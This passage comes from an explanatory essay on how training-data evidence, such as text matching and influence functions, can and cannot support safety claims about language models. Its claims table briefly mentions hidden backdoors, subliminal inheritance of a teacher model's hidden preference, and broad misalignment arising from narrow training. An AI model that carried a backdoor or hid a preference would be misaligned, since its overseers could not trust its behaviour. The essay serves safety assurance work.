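A match proves that the words are in the corpus, but not that the model learned them from that page, since it may have learned the same fact from many others. The absence of a match proves even less, because the model may have reworded its source. In a test on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke up the matching sequences in longer passages, so the true source no longer ranked first. Text matching would be useless for tracing subliminal learning, because a search for the student's answer about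 wolves would return pages about wolves and none of the number sequences.

Influence functions address the causal question directly. They estimate how a prediction would change if the developer retrained the model without a given document. For document *z* in a corpus of *n* documents, the estimated increase in the loss on the output is

Δ ≈ (1/*n*) *g*ₒᵀ H⁻¹ *g*_z

Here *g*_z lists how the loss on the document responds to a small change in each weight, and *g*ₒ does the same for the output. H is a matrix that describes how those responses change as the weights change. A positive result means that the model would have assigned the output a lower probability without the document.

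For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (2024) identifies this assumption as a source of error.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) used a related method to make such estimates for a model with 8 billion weights and 160 billion tokens of training data. The method was the best of those tested at finding passages that influenced the model's answers, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. An investigator therefore has to decide whether to look for where a fact is written or for what made the model repeat it.

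The accuracy of influence functions is in dispute. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed relatively poorly across several tasks. *Under the Influence* (2026) was more favourable, finding that high-scoring documents were relevant on average, though they did not always have the property under investigation. A developer can use the scores to identify documents that may have influenced the model, but confirming this would require retraining without those documents, which is practical only for small models.

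### Reviewed code and reviewed data

Reviewing source code does not guarantee safe behaviour either. Reviewers can overlook an error or, as with the tank controller, approve a program that meets a wrong requirement. It would be unfair to reject data review merely because it is imperfect.

A reviewer can conclude more from code than from a corpus. A line of code can determine what a program does in untested cases, but a document in a corpus, like an example in the speed network's training data, does not determine the answer to a new question. When a reviewed program fails, engineers can also usually find the responsible lines and show the reviewer what to look for next time, whereas there was nothing for a reader to find in the number sequences.

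Approving the documents also does not determine which model will result. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, models with the same starting weights and corpus but different document orders responded very differently to the same later training. Evidence from one of these models would therefore not automatically apply to another.

### Sorting safety claims

How much data evidence is worth depends on the claim it has to support. Some claims concern what the model did not have a chance to learn, others how it tends to behave, and a few how often it will fail:

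| Claim about the model | Role of data evidence | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It did not train on the exact questions in a certain test | Main support | Proof that the developer used the recorded corpus |
| It does not know the details of a rare, dangerous method | Main support | Tests without supplied text, before and after further training |
| It cannot help an attacker who supplies the relevant papers | Assists a little | Tests with the papers supplied, and other safeguards |
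| It has no hidden backdoor | Assists, through control of sources | Tests, and monitoring in use |
| It has not inherited a teacher's hidden preference | Assists, by identifying the teacher | Tests of both teacher and student |
| Narrow training data has not made it broadly misaligned | Assists, by showing where to test | Tests in situations that resemble the data |
| It tends to choose safe actions | Assists | Realistic tests after all training is complete |
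| It fails dangerously less than once in a billion hours | Cannot establish | Far more operating experience than anyone could collect |
| It will behave safely in situations nobody has foreseen | Cannot establish | No test can cover these, so limits on what the model can do |

As models improve, showing that a rare, dangerous method was absent from the corpus may no longer be enough to show that the model lacks it. O'Brien and colleagues tested models far too weak to work out a missing method. A frontier model that knows general chemistry and biology might reconstruct one from textbooks that every reviewer had approved. For such a model, the method's absence from the corpus could only be supporting evidence, and the developer would have to test whether the model can derive the method.
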